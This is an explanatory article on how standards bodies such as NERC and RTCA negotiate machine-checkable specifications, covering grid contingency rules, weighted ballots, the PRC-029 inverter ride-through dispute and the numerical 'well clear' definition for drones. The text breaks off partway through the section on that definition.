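# Getting stakeholders to agree on machine-checkable specifications for contested infrastructure

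## What a machine-checkable specification is and why its content is disputed

A machine-checkable specification is a statement of what a system must do, exact enough for a computer to decide whether a design, a record of behaviour or a proof satisfies it. "The air in the incubator stays between 97 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit" qualifies, but "the incubator keeps the baby comfortably warm" does not, because a computer cannot tell what counts as comfortable. Power grids, air traffic and medical devices all depend on rules with numbers like these. Manufacturers, operators, customers and regulators negotiate the numbers in committees, which adopt the result, called a consensus standard by engineers, by vote or general agreement.

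People can easily agree on a vague requirement such as "comfortably warm". Once the specification gives a range of 97 to 100 degrees, somebody may have to buy a better thermometer, and somebody else has to explain why the lower limit is 97 and not 96.

Different bodies run this negotiation in each industry. For the North American grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, drafts the reliability standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them for the United States or sends them back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) concerns five proposed standards that NERC wrote on FERC's instructions. In US aviation, committees of industry and government experts at RTCA, a private non-profit, write performance standards for airborne equipment, and the Federal Aviation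 Administration (FAA) decides what may fly, often by reference to those standards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write many of the technical standards that manufacturers cite to the FDA as evidence.

The question has now come up for AI because companies are giving AI agents consequential work in finance, software and medicine. Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that the field has no shared discipline for writing checkable statements of what those agents may do, and that experts in each domain cannot write formal ones directly. Research efforts such as Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British funding agency ARIA, aim to check AI systems against specifications, but people would first have to agree on what the specifications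 contain.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Parties to a standard often misunderstand each other's arguments because they are talking about different kinds of statement. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, distinguishes three kinds. A requirement describes what people want to be true in the world. A specification describes what the machine must do, in terms of things it can sense and control. An environment assumption describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page that uses the 1997 definitions, marks the difference by grammatical mood, stating assumptions as facts ("the wheels turn") and requirements and specifications as wishes.

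One relation ties them together. Write A for the assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. Then whoever proposes S owes everyone else an argument that

A and S together imply R,

meaning that in every situation where A and S both hold, R holds as well. A and S must also be consistent with each other. A contradiction implies anything, so without that condition a specification that no machine could ever meet would count as a success.

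In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car whose automatic handbrake is required to release when the driver wants to set off. No sensor detects what the driver wants, so the engineers specify that the controller must release the brake when the engine-speed signal reads "up". This specification satisfies the requirement if the signal reads "up" exactly when the engine speeds up, the brake obeys the controller, the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses it exactly when she wants to go. But on a hot day, the air conditioning starts and the engine speeds up to drive it. The controller then releases the handbrake, as specified, even though the driver doesn't want to set off.

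Something similar happened to a real aircraft on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and one pilot and one passenger died. An airliner's ground spoilers (panels on the wing that destroy lift) and reverse thrust help it stop, but they must not activate in the air. The computer therefore needed a checkable stand-in for "the aircraft is on the ground". According to the official accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the spoilers would extend only if both main landing gears had compressed their shock absorbers, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust needed both shock absorbers compressed.

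The crew landed fast, with a tailwind, banking to the right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The extra speed kept so much lift on the wings that little weight reached the gear, according to a technical account on the University of Bielefeld site, and the tyres slid on the water instead of spinning up. For those nine seconds the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

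The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, above all the decision to continue a landing that the pilots could still have abandoned. They treated the braking system's design as a limit on what the crew could do afterwards. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from an unstated assumption that wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. Even so, the spoilers and reversers worked exactly as their designers had specified, and an aircraft already on the runway could not use them.

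### Three separate things to disagree about

Each of these statements can be wrong while the others are right, and different people will be able to notice each error. The FAA-sponsored *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009) uses the thermostat of an infant incubator as its running example. A nurse sets a desired temperature range, and the thermostat switches a heater on and off to keep the air within that range. The range must lie between 97°F and 100°F. Below 97°F, the baby may lose too much heat and its heart rate may drop. Above 100°F, doctors may mistake the baby's warmth for a fever and perform an unnecessary lumbar puncture.

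A paediatrician might think those limits wrong for very premature babies. That is a disagreement about the requirement, which engineering can't settle. A nurse might accept the limits but object to the handbook's assumption that the air warms or cools by no more than 1°F per minute. That assumption holds only while the incubator is properly shut, and she knows how often the door is open. An engineer could agree with both of them and still dislike the specification, perhaps because a heater that switches on only after the temperature has dropped below the range will always act too late.

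Parties can also disagree about whether a statement is an assumption about the surroundings or a requirement on the system, and most of the money at stake may depend on that choice. Lempia and Miller describe the assumptions and requirements as together forming a contract, in which the system must meet its requirements if the assumptions hold. If the nurse sets the range with a dial whose pointers physically cannot leave the permitted band, the thermostat's maker can safely assume sensible settings. If a keypad replaces the dial, somebody must write software to reject bad entries, and the duty to prevent bad settings moves from the dial's supplier to the thermostat's maker.

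Assumptions about how people will behave are the hardest to allocate. In *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) specified a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They point out that the system relies mainly on the pilot to move the aircraft, and the pilot may not follow the instruction. A committee can assume that pilots obey, or it can demand, at greater cost, a system that copes when they don't.

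### Checking two power lines

A small example from the power grid can be checked by hand. Two parallel lines feed a town that has no other supply. Each line is carrying 60 megawatts (MW) and has a rating of 100 MW, the most it can carry continuously without overheating. The rule is that losing one line must not overload the other. If one line fails, its power shifts to the other almost at once. The remaining line then carries 120 MW, which is 20 MW over its rating, so the check fails.

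The requirement here is that the town keeps its electricity through an ordinary fault. The specification is an inequality: if either line fails, the flow on the other must not exceed its rating. The assumptions include that the town draws 120 MW, that the remaining line can actually carry 100 MW on a hot afternoon, and that the two lines do not fail together.

A computer could check the rule against measured data. The operator records the flow on each line and the temperature of the wires through a summer, and a program searches the record for any moment above the limit. Of the available methods, only this one uses measurements from the actual wires, so only it can reveal that the rating was too generous or that the town has outgrown its forecast. But it covers only what happened, so a summer in which neither line failed provides almost no evidence about failures.

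Alternatively, the parties can agree on an executable reference, a program whose output they all accept as the right answer. They run the same cases through the reference and the operator's own software and compare the results. This is a good way to settle disputes over what a rule means, because the reference produces an answer for any case someone brings. But if the reference contains a mistake, all the parties will have accepted it as correct, and two programs that agree on a thousand cases may still differ on the next one. Leveson and colleagues likewise argue that testing a specification by running it gives confidence only in the cases that were run.

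A formal proof is a mathematical argument in which a computer has checked every step, and it covers all the cases at once. The proof for the two lines is short. Let T be the total power flowing to the town. If either line fails, the other carries all of T, so the rule holds for every T up to 100 MW and for no T above it. No finite set of tests could establish this for every value of T.

However, the proof covers only a model containing two lines and the number 100. If hot weather cuts the true capacity to 90 MW, the proof remains valid but the line overheats at 95 MW. Writing the rule in formal notation does not reliably reveal what is missing, either. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, notes that people often suggest it does, but that no experiment had confirmed this. She also cites psychological studies in which people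 who received an incomplete picture of a problem solved it less well than people who received no picture, apparently because they took the picture to be complete. Both experts and novices made this mistake, and a committee given a neat formal list of assumptions may make it too.

In practice, grid planners run simulations. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, the rule on which the two-line example is based, requires them to build a computer model of their network, simulate a list of equipment failures, and check whether the limits hold. They do this every year for selected conditions, including peak demand in the near future and five years out, and vary inputs such as the demand forecast to see how much the results change. This comes close to a proof for a two-line system, but on a real network it covers only the listed failures at the chosen levels of demand.

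### What the parties would argue about

Nobody disputes that 120 is more than 100. The arguments are about everything that goes into the comparison.

Stakeholders may disagree about which failures a specification should list and how strictly it should treat each one. Every list includes the loss of one line. If the two lines hang from the same towers, one collapse takes out both, and NERC lists that event too, but with looser requirements. The town is allowed to lose power in that case because the fault itself disconnects its customers. Wildfires, cyberattacks and the loss of every line along a shared corridor belong to a further class of extreme events. Planners must study the ones they expect to be most severe. If the simulation shows a failure spreading through the network, they must evaluate ways to reduce the risk, but they need not meet the ordinary limits. A hospital in the town would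 probably want the collapse of shared towers to count as an ordinary failure, while the company that would have to build a separate route would not.

Whether the plan passes also depends on which rating the owner sets. Wires take time to heat up, so owners often allow a higher load for a short period. Suppose the owner accepts 130 MW for thirty minutes. The 120 MW on the surviving line then passes if operators can reduce the load within those thirty minutes, because NERC permits planners to count on adjustments such as starting another generator only if operators can complete them within the time the rating allows. A 20 MW generator in the town would qualify if it starts in ten minutes, but not if it needs an hour. The choice of rating is also worth a good deal of money. Under the 100 MW limit, the two lines can safely carry only 100 MW between them, half of what they could carry with no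 rule. Under the 130 MW limit, they can carry 130 MW. Whoever sells power to the town gains the extra 30 MW, while the line's owner bears more of the wear and the risk of damage.

Cutting off customers would also work. If an automatic switch disconnects 20 MW of demand the moment a line fails, the surviving line carries exactly 100 MW. The standard generally forbids planners to rely on this for the loss of a single line, but FERC's rule, *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards*, describes an exception for limited circumstances, with a firm cap on the amount disconnected. This compromise followed FERC's 2012 rejection of NERC's earlier wording. Planners may also rely on disconnection when events beyond their control delay a permanent fix, if they document the alternatives they considered.

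The standard omits some of the numbers. It requires voltages to stay within "acceptable limits" but leaves each planning organisation to set them. A computer can therefore check a plan only after the organisation has set its limits, and neighbouring organisations may set different ones.

The last dispute is over who pays. When a plan fails the check, NERC requires a written plan to correct the failure and gives examples of what it may include: new lines, automatic disconnection of generators, operating procedures, or programmes that change how much power customers use. A third line would bring the town's supply within the rule, and electricity customers over a wide area might pay for it. Running the local generator all day, so that the lines carry only 100 MW, would also pass, but someone would have to pay for the fuel. Paying a factory to use 20 MW less would pass too. If the lines carried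 power out of a wind farm instead of into a town, disconnecting 20 MW of turbines whenever a line failed would satisfy the same inequality, but the wind farm's owner would lose sales. The standard has no formula for choosing among these options or dividing the cost.

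## Who votes on a specification and what happens when the vote fails

On the North American grid, the companies that must follow and pay for a standard normally vote on it before NERC's board may adopt it. FERC can order or reject a standard, but it cannot write the text. So when the companies vote down a standard that FERC ordered, as happened twice in 2024, neither side can put one in place alone.

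### From a request to a binding rule

A NERC standard begins as a Standard Authorization Request, a document that describes a problem and the scope of a rule to fix it. The request may follow an accident, a study by one of NERC's technical groups or an order from FERC. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper on possible reforms, sets out the next steps. An elected Standards Committee of industry representatives oversees the project, and a drafting team, which relies heavily on industry volunteers, writes the text. NERC posts the draft for at least 45 days of public comment. During the first 30 days, any member of the Registered Ballot Body, the standing list of organisations and individuals entitled to vote, may join the ballot pool for that standard. The pool votes in the last ten days of the comment period.

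If the draft fails, the team usually revises it in response to the comments and posts it for another round of comment and voting. The Standards Committee can also end the project or send the request back to be reconsidered. Once the team has answered the objections as well as it can and plans no more substantive changes, NERC holds a final ballot, in which every earlier vote stands unless the voter changes it. The team may skip this step if the previous ballot reached 85% approval. If the board then adopts the standard, NERC submits it to FERC for approval, and Canadian authorities decide separately.

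### How NERC counts the votes

The ballot body has ten segments: transmission owners, regional grid operators, utilities that supply customers, utilities that depend on others' transmission lines, generators, power marketers, large customers, small customers, governments, and the regional bodies that help NERC enforce its standards. A company and its affiliates share one vote in each segment for which they qualify, so a utility that owns transmission lines, runs power stations and supplies customers can vote three times.

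NERC doesn't simply add up the votes, because transmission owners would then swamp the handful of large customers. It works out the share of support within each segment and combines the shares. Let Y be the number of yes votes in a segment, and N the number of no votes that came with a written comment. NERC leaves out abstentions and no votes without comments, so opponents must explain themselves if they want to affect the result. A segment with ten or more counted votes has a weight w of 1. In a smaller segment each counted vote adds one-tenth, so w = (Y + N)/10. Then

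approval = sum of [w × Y/(Y + N)] ÷ sum of w,

where both sums run over all the segments that voted. The draft passes if approval reaches two-thirds and at least 75% of the ballot pool has responded.

Here is an invented ballot with only four segments.

| Segment | Yes | No, with comments | Weight | Weight × share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 60 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
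| Utilities that supply customers | 40 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Generators | 30 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Large customers | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Total | 130 | 52 | 3.2 | 2.15 |

Approval is 2.15 ÷ 3.2, or 67.2%, so the draft passes by half a percentage point even though every large customer that voted opposed it. If a third factory owner had joined the pool and voted no, the total weight would have risen to 3.3, approval would have fallen to 65.2%, and the draft would have failed. With ten factory owners opposed, approval would have been 53.8%. The sliding weight is sensible, since without it two factories would count for as much as eighty transmission owners. But a group too small or too busy to find ten voters loses influence over rules that may affect it as much as anyone.

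Even this formula is ambiguous. The 2025 paper describes the final step as dividing by the number of segments voting, which in the invented ballot means dividing by 4 and rejecting the draft. In practice, NERC divides by the total weight. NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary*, the tally for a standard on the physical security of substations, gives 3.888 ÷ 6.4, or 60.75%. Nine segments voted, so dividing by nine would have given 43%. The draft fell short either way, but the wording could change the result of a close vote. A body that writes its own voting rule could avoid the problem by publishing a worked example beside it. The same tally also shows how few customers can take part in a ballot. One small customer voted, with a weight of 0.1, and the only large customer in the pool did not respond.

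### The fight over ride-through

Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, which convert their output into the grid's alternating current. When a short circuit occurs on a transmission line, the voltage dips briefly over a wide area. A conventional generator has tonnes of spinning metal to carry it through the dip. An inverter reacts within milliseconds according to its settings, and some settings make it cut its output or disconnect. If many plants do this together, the grid loses a large block of generation when it is already under strain. Engineers call it ride-through when a plant stays connected and keeps operating during such a disturbance.

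In October 2023 FERC issued Order 901, which required NERC to write new standards for inverter-based plants. FERC cited twelve NERC reports on how these plants had behaved in disturbances, and pointed out that the industry had known of the problem since at least 2016. The ride-through standard was due by 4 November 2024. NERC could exempt existing plants from the voltage limits only if the plants would need new hardware to comply.

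The drafting team responded with a standard called PRC-029-1, which has tables showing the minimum time a plant must stay on at each voltage and frequency level. (Frequency on the North American grid is normally 60 cycles per second, and it falls when generation falls short of demand.) A computer can compare these tables with a recording from the plant. The voltage rules even specify that a plant must ride through up to four deviations in any ten seconds and may disconnect if there are more.

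Owners could check the tables to see whether their equipment would fail. The ballot pool rejected the draft three times, and the third vote closed on 12 August 2024, less than three months before FERC's deadline.

Three days later the board used Section 321 of NERC's rules for the first time, having held the power for more than a decade. Section 321 applies only when a ballot pool has rejected a standard that NERC needs to answer a regulator's directive. The board told the Standards Committee and NERC's staff to hold a public technical conference, revise the draft and put the new text to the voters within 45 days, by 30 September. If the new text received 60% of the weighted vote, instead of the usual two-thirds, the board could consider adopting it.

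The conference took place on 4 and 5 September. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024) records what the participants argued about, how they voted in straw polls, and why NERC sometimes overruled them.

The first argument was about what "ride-through" means. The rejected draft required the "entire" plant to stay connected and to keep operating "in its entirety", which critics called too broad and ambiguous. A solar farm may have hundreds of inverters, and it isn't obvious whether the plant has failed if three trip and the rest keep running. Commenters had proposed ten alternatives, and the organisers put the four most distinct wordings to a straw poll. The winner, with 68%, defined ride-through as an "ability to withstand" disturbances "inside defined limits" and to continue operating "as specified". A version close to the rejected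 draft, but without "entire", got 16%, the rejected draft got 12%, and the remaining option got 4%.

After the conference, NERC staff met with representatives of the Standards Committee, some of the drafting team and FERC staff. They set aside the 68% definition because they found all three phrases unclear and too hard to use in a term that several standards would share. They adapted the 16% version instead, so ride-through now means a plant "remains connected and continues to operate" through voltage or frequency disturbances.

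There are good arguments for this choice, although it looks high-handed. A plant able to withstand a voltage dip might still shut down because somebody chose cautious settings, and FERC wanted to stop exactly that. NERC's manual also forbids performance requirements inside definitions, so the numbers had to go in the tables anyway. The critics did get the word "entire" removed. However, a small meeting made the choice, and staff of the agency that would later approve the standard took part in it, which is less comfortable.

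The frequency limits divided people more sharply, because the rejected draft went beyond IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary standard from the engineers' professional body. Manufacturers had designed most of their equipment to meet the IEEE values. Panellists said that many plants designed before 2014 could not meet the new limits. One estimated that this was true of about 20 gigawatts of installed capacity, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors, but NERC was still looking for firmer figures when it wrote its summary. Panellists also objected that nobody had studied whether plants needed to withstand frequency changes as fast as 5 hertz per second, and that the recent incidents NERC had presented all involved voltage.

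The straw polls covered existing and future plants separately. For existing plants, 64% of those voting wanted to keep the limits from an older standard, PRC-024, while 29% preferred the IEEE values and 6% the draft. For future plants, 90% chose the IEEE values and 10% the draft. NERC adopted the IEEE values for both. It had evidence that most existing plants could already meet them, and that owners were still installing plants without setting the controls to use the hardware's full capability. Keeping the old limits would have required less of those plants than they were designed to do. NERC also dropped its stricter draft. The rule was meant to keep plants connected to the grid, but under the draft owners might have had to disconnect a large amount of generation to refit it, some of it for months, for benefits that nobody had studied.

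In data NERC had collected earlier, about half of the plants that would fail the rejected draft would still fail under the IEEE limits. FERC's order had mentioned exemptions from the voltage rules but not the frequency rules, and the drafting team had been advised that this ruled out frequency exemptions. After the conference, NERC decided otherwise and allowed them if the owner could document a hardware limit. Owners complained that some manufacturers had gone out of business and that others might treat their design data as trade secrets, so NERC let owners withhold proprietary information from everyone except the body that enforces the standard.

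In October 2024 the revised draft cleared the 60% threshold and the board adopted it. NERC filed it with FERC on 4 November, the last day allowed. The redrafting probably mattered more than the lower threshold, since the opponents had by then won concessions on all three points. Much of the evidence that changed NERC's mind came from equipment manufacturers, six of which answered a request NERC sent before the conference. An earlier request might have avoided a ballot or two.

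### What the vote had missed

FERC approved the standard in July 2025 in Order 909, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), and told NERC to do more work on three matters. Owners needed clearer guidance on which documents would prove a hardware limit. Some plants that connect through high-voltage direct-current lines might overheat their equipment if they followed the voltage rules in full. Developers also had projects under way that would miss the cut-off for exemptions, which covered only plants in service by the standard's effective date. Commenters warned that owners might retire existing plants early or cancel plants under construction.

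FERC thought the last two concerns plausible, but noted that commenters had not raised them in response to its earlier orders. They surfaced after three failed ballots, a public conference and a successful vote. In 2024 NERC was focused on the disputes it already knew about, and 45 days left little time to look for others. FERC gave NERC twelve months from the order's effective date to decide whether the two groups needed relief and to propose any changes. It also asked for a report on how the exemptions affect reliability, due eighteen months after the period for requesting exemptions ends. The report should show whether the concession to old plants significantly harmed reliability.

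The revision, PRC-029-2, passed much more easily, with 88.12% in a vote that ended on 13 July 2026, according to the *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) from the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC). NYSRC, which sets additional reliability rules for the state, voted no.

### Reforming the ballot

NERC's board used Section 321 again in 2024, for standards on keeping generators running in cold weather. The board had now used it twice in a year, after not using it for more than ten years, and this persuaded NERC that something was wrong with the ordinary procedure. Low participation was further evidence of a problem. NERC's 2025 paper reports that membership of the ballot body fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and that four of the ten segments had never reached full weight. Only a small share of eligible companies had joined.

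The paper lists several likely reasons. Some organisations could not keep up with the number of drafts. A company that missed the sign-up period for the first ballot usually had to stay out for the rest of the project, even if later drafts affected it more. Some members voted no because they had not read the proposal. Companies that could vote in several segments sometimes cast votes that contradicted each other or their own management's statements. In a survey, some respondents also complained that large utilities could dominate by voting in many segments.

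NERC had already tried smaller changes. In 2023 it shortened some of the later comment periods, created the 85% shortcut and gave its board the power to order new standards on its own initiative. It also gave up its accreditation with the American National Standards Institute, whose model the ballot had followed. NERC told FERC in 2025 that the changes had "only a modest effect" on speed and flexibility.

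A task force of industry representatives and trustees then considered more drastic changes. One option was to replace the ballot body with a standing panel of 22 people, two from each of eleven sectors, who would consult their sectors and publish reasons for their votes. For standards that FERC had ordered, the panel's vote would have been only advisory. Another was to abolish voting. NERC would publish a draft, invite public comments, respond to them and send the result to the board, much as FERC does with its own rules. The law would probably allow this. The Federal Power Act requires notice, public comment, due process, openness and a balance of interests, and FERC ruled in 2006 that more than one kind of procedure could satisfy it.

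The recommendations that NERC's board accepted in February 2026 kept the ballot but moved it to the end of the process. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) describes the draft rules that staff wrote to carry them out. Stakeholders would comment early, while the text was still easy to change, and the ballot would confirm that they agreed. A new subcommittee would replace the Standards Committee and could pause or stop a project at any stage. NERC would also merge the two customer segments, combine generators with marketers, and broaden the government segment into a public-interest group that excludes the authorities that approve standards.

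Merging the customer segments would not by itself give customers more influence. Under NERC's present formula, four large customers and four small ones have a combined weight of 0.8 whether they vote in one segment or two. If both segments were full, merging them would cut their combined weight from 2 to 1. Merging generators with marketers would help customers a little, because those two groups would share a weight of 1 instead of their usual 2, but only recruiting more customers would increase customers' influence substantially.

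None of this is in force yet. The ballot body must approve changes to the standards manual by two-thirds, so the voters must agree to change their own voting rules. NERC took informal comments in May and June 2026. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, told companies in its *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) to join the ballot pool for the new manual by 9 October. NERC plans to bring the whole package to its board in spring 2027, and FERC must then approve it.

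#### Would a weaker ballot be better?

The case for weakening the ballot is that most of the people who vote on a rule would have to pay for it. They can delay it for years while the risk falls on the public, who have very little weight in the vote. FERC reviews every standard anyway. A comment process would let a small company or a member of the public make an argument without first joining a segment, and would stop anyone from making the same argument three times.

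However, a comment process doesn't measure how many people accept a draft. NERC acknowledged that this could lead to more challenges later, whereas companies now challenge few of its standards once it has filed them. Respondents to its survey also defended the two-thirds threshold as protection against poorly supported rules. Utilities that own no transmission lines were worried about an early version of the reforms, which would have merged their segment with that of the utilities that supply customers. APPA and TAPS (2025), two associations that represent the utilities without lines, argued that their members pay twice, once for their own compliance and again, through transmission charges, for that of the line owners. They added that more than 70% of the utilities that supply customers also own lines, so a merger would obscure the smaller group's views. The list of changes that NERC gave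 its board in June 2026 does not include that merger.

Other outsiders broadly favoured the reforms, with reservations. RTO Insider, a trade publication, reported that most stakeholders thought the proposals were a good start but wanted more work on fairness. WIRAB (2026), an advisory body for the western grid, said its staff had encouraged straw polls before formal voting and warned against committees with overlapping roles.

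Recent projects suggest that voting causes only part of the delay. A standard on reporting sudden losses of solar and wind generation received 32% support in September 2023 and 91% in January 2026. The drafting team took informal comments early in 2024 but did not post another draft for a vote until November 2025, so most of the delay came between the ballots. A revised standard on attacks against substations did spend two years in repeated voting, and support rose from 12% to 47%, then 57%, then 79%. One dispute was whether planners should always simulate the type of short circuit that is usually the worst, and the team let companies choose another type if they could justify it. Voters evidently won concessions by persisting, but two years was a long delay because the attacks had already begun.

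NERC can also be quick under the existing rules. It started a project on data centres and cryptocurrency mines on 16 March 2026, after some of them had unexpectedly disconnected from the grid in large numbers. The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October, seven months later (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC had borrowed one idea from the reforms, an advisory group that included companies the new rules would cover. But its June plan limited the first phase to matters such as sharing data, studying new connections and answering operators' instructions in an emergency. The plan left voltage and frequency ride-through for data centres to a later phase, so NERC has yet to settle the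 kind of numbers that caused three failed ballots for solar and wind plants.

The evidence therefore favours early consultation more than a weaker vote. In the ride-through case, a conference and a request for manufacturers' data achieved in a few weeks what three ballots had not. NERC's existing rules would have allowed both before the first ballot.

### Choosing the members, the threshold and the tie-breaker

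RTCA's aviation committees don't use weighted voting. They look for consensus after members have heard the objections, and a senior RTCA committee approves the finished document. No group loses voting weight for having fewer than ten voters, and a single engineer with a good objection is more likely to get the text changed. But outsiders have no figure to show whether a document had wide support or its opponents were worn out. Slow committees are also less of a problem for RTCA than for NERC, because RTCA's documents are voluntary until the FAA relies on them.

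The usual mistake in choosing members for a similar process is to invite only those who already attend. A useful test is to ask who would have to buy, redesign or switch off something if the draft became binding tomorrow, including people whose equipment is still on order. If new categories of affected equipment come to light only when the regulator asks for comments, as they did with PRC-029-1, the membership was too narrow or the consultation too short. Other warning signs are voting segments that never fill and votes against the draft that give no reasons, which may come from people who haven't had time to read it.

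Changes in the vote between rounds show whether a threshold is too high. Support for the substation standard kept rising as the drafters responded to criticism, so the two-thirds rule was still improving the standard. If support had stayed at 57% for three rounds with the same objections each time, the threshold would have let a minority veto it. If a threshold is too low, problems appear after adoption, when those who lost the vote file many exemption requests with the regulator or the regulator returns the rule.

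Somebody must also be able to break a deadlock, and Section 321 has some features worth copying. It applies only where a regulator has already ordered a rule, it sets a deadline, and it requires a published account of the alternatives and another vote. But opponents have less reason to bargain if they expect the board to step in, as do drafters to listen if they expect a 60% threshold, so frequent use is a sign that the ordinary process has stopped working. Having FERC's staff in the redrafting meeting saved time because they could tell NERC which changes were likely to be acceptable, but it also made FERC's later approval a less independent check.

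## Turning a phrase of judgement into numbers: how far drones must stay from other aircraft

NERC's voters were arguing over tables that a drafting team had already filled with numbers, but the people who wrote standards for large drones had to start from the phrase "well clear". Under US flight rules, a pilot who must give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". The rules give no distance, so pilots look out of the window and decide for themselves. *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation* (Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes, 2011) suggests that regulators probably left the phrase vague on purpose, to allow for pilots' judgement.

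A drone has nobody on board to look out for other aircraft, so its remote pilot depends on a detect-and-avoid system, a set of sensors, software and displays that warns of approaching traffic. The software needs a formula for "well clear". A workshop sponsored by the FAA had proposed calling two aircraft well clear if they were far enough apart not to set off a collision avoidance manoeuvre. Weibel and colleagues objected that different pilots and systems start such manoeuvres at different moments, so the meaning of "well clear" could change whenever somebody introduced new equipment.

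In 2011 the US Department of Defense set up the Sense and Avoid Science and Research Panel to recommend a numerical definition. Two years later RTCA formed Special Committee 228 (SC-228) to write performance standards for detect-and-avoid equipment around that definition, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems in the National Airspace System* (Muñoz, Dutle and colleagues, 2016).

### Deriving a distance from collision risk

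The panel coordinated research by NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Weibel and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory proposed using simulation to find where the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable, and setting the boundary of "well clear" there.

The researchers began with a statistical model of how aircraft behave when no controller is directing them, built from a year of US radar data. They used it to generate ten million encounters, each starting with an intruder about three nautical miles from the other aircraft. Neither aircraft took avoiding action. They then counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each position relative to the other aircraft, they calculated the share of intruders passing through it that went on to a near mid-air collision.

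An intruder 4,000 feet straight ahead at the same altitude had a 10% chance. The line marking a 5% chance ran about 8,000 feet ahead of the aircraft but only about 200 feet above it. The distance ahead corresponded to roughly 45 seconds before the closest approach.

The simulation modelled both aircraft on existing crewed traffic, not slow drones, and ignored the danger from wake turbulence. No simulation could show that a 5% chance of a near collision after a violation was the right risk to accept, but the panel used that figure as its safety criterion. *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres, 2019) reports that the panel's recommended definition had to stay below 5% and achieved 2.2%.

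On safety grounds alone, a very large volume would have been best, but the panel also considered its effect on other traffic. If the volume were too large, drones would keep turning away from aircraft that controllers had already separated safely. Many airliners carry TCAS II, which issues instructions to climb or descend when a collision threatens, so a drone could be legally well clear of an airliner whose crew were already making an emergency manoeuvre if the volume were too small. NASA's *Overview of ACES Simulation for Evaluating SARP Well-Clear Definitions* shows how researchers scored the candidate definitions for both problems, using the number of violations per flight hour and the share of violations in which TCAS had already intervened.

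### The three conditions

Hardy, Jack and Hoffler, in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*, set out the definition that SC-228 published. A drone is no longer well clear when all of these are true at once:

- modified tau, an estimate of the time left until the closest approach, is between 0 and 35 seconds;
- the horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 feet;
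- the vertical separation is at most 450 feet.

Vertical separation is the current difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Horizontal miss distance is the predicted distance across the ground between them at their closest approach, if both hold their course and speed. It is zero for two aircraft flying straight at each other, even if they are still miles apart.

Modified tau takes more explaining. Plain tau is the distance between the aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing, so 12,000 feet at 300 feet per second gives 40 seconds. This works badly for aircraft flying almost side by side. If they are 3,000 feet apart and closing at 10 feet per second, plain tau is a comfortable 300 seconds, but a sudden turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. The designers of TCAS therefore built in a protective distance, called DMOD:

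modified tau = (r² − DMOD²) ÷ (r × closing speed),

where r is the present horizontal distance. SC-228 set DMOD at 4,000 feet. Inside that distance modified tau counts as zero, however slowly the aircraft are closing.

Suppose a drone and a light aircraft are closing at 300 feet per second, about 178 knots. When they are 12,000 feet apart, modified tau is (144,000,000 − 16,000,000) ÷ (12,000 × 300), or 35.6 seconds, and they are still well clear. At 11,800 feet apart, it falls to 34.8 seconds, and they are no longer well clear if the other two conditions also hold. If the light aircraft is going to pass 5,000 feet to one side, there is no violation. At twice the closing speed, the boundary moves out to about 21,700 feet.

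Distances like these determine what equipment a drone must carry. The radar that SC-228 specified to go with the definition has to detect a twin-engined King Air at 6.7 nautical miles, and it weighs more than 50 pounds. The committee also had to assume that the drone can turn at three degrees per second or faster and that it flies between 40 and 200 knots below 10,000 feet. Faster drones need to detect traffic from further away, and slower ones need more time to get out of its path.

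### How 700 feet became 450

The first version SC-228 announced had a vertical limit of 700 feet. According to Inside GNSS's report from one of the committee's meetings, *RTCA Standards Committee Grapples with UAS Collision Avoidance Rules*, this version was the best at minimising TCAS interventions. The working group still had concerns about how it would work in practice.

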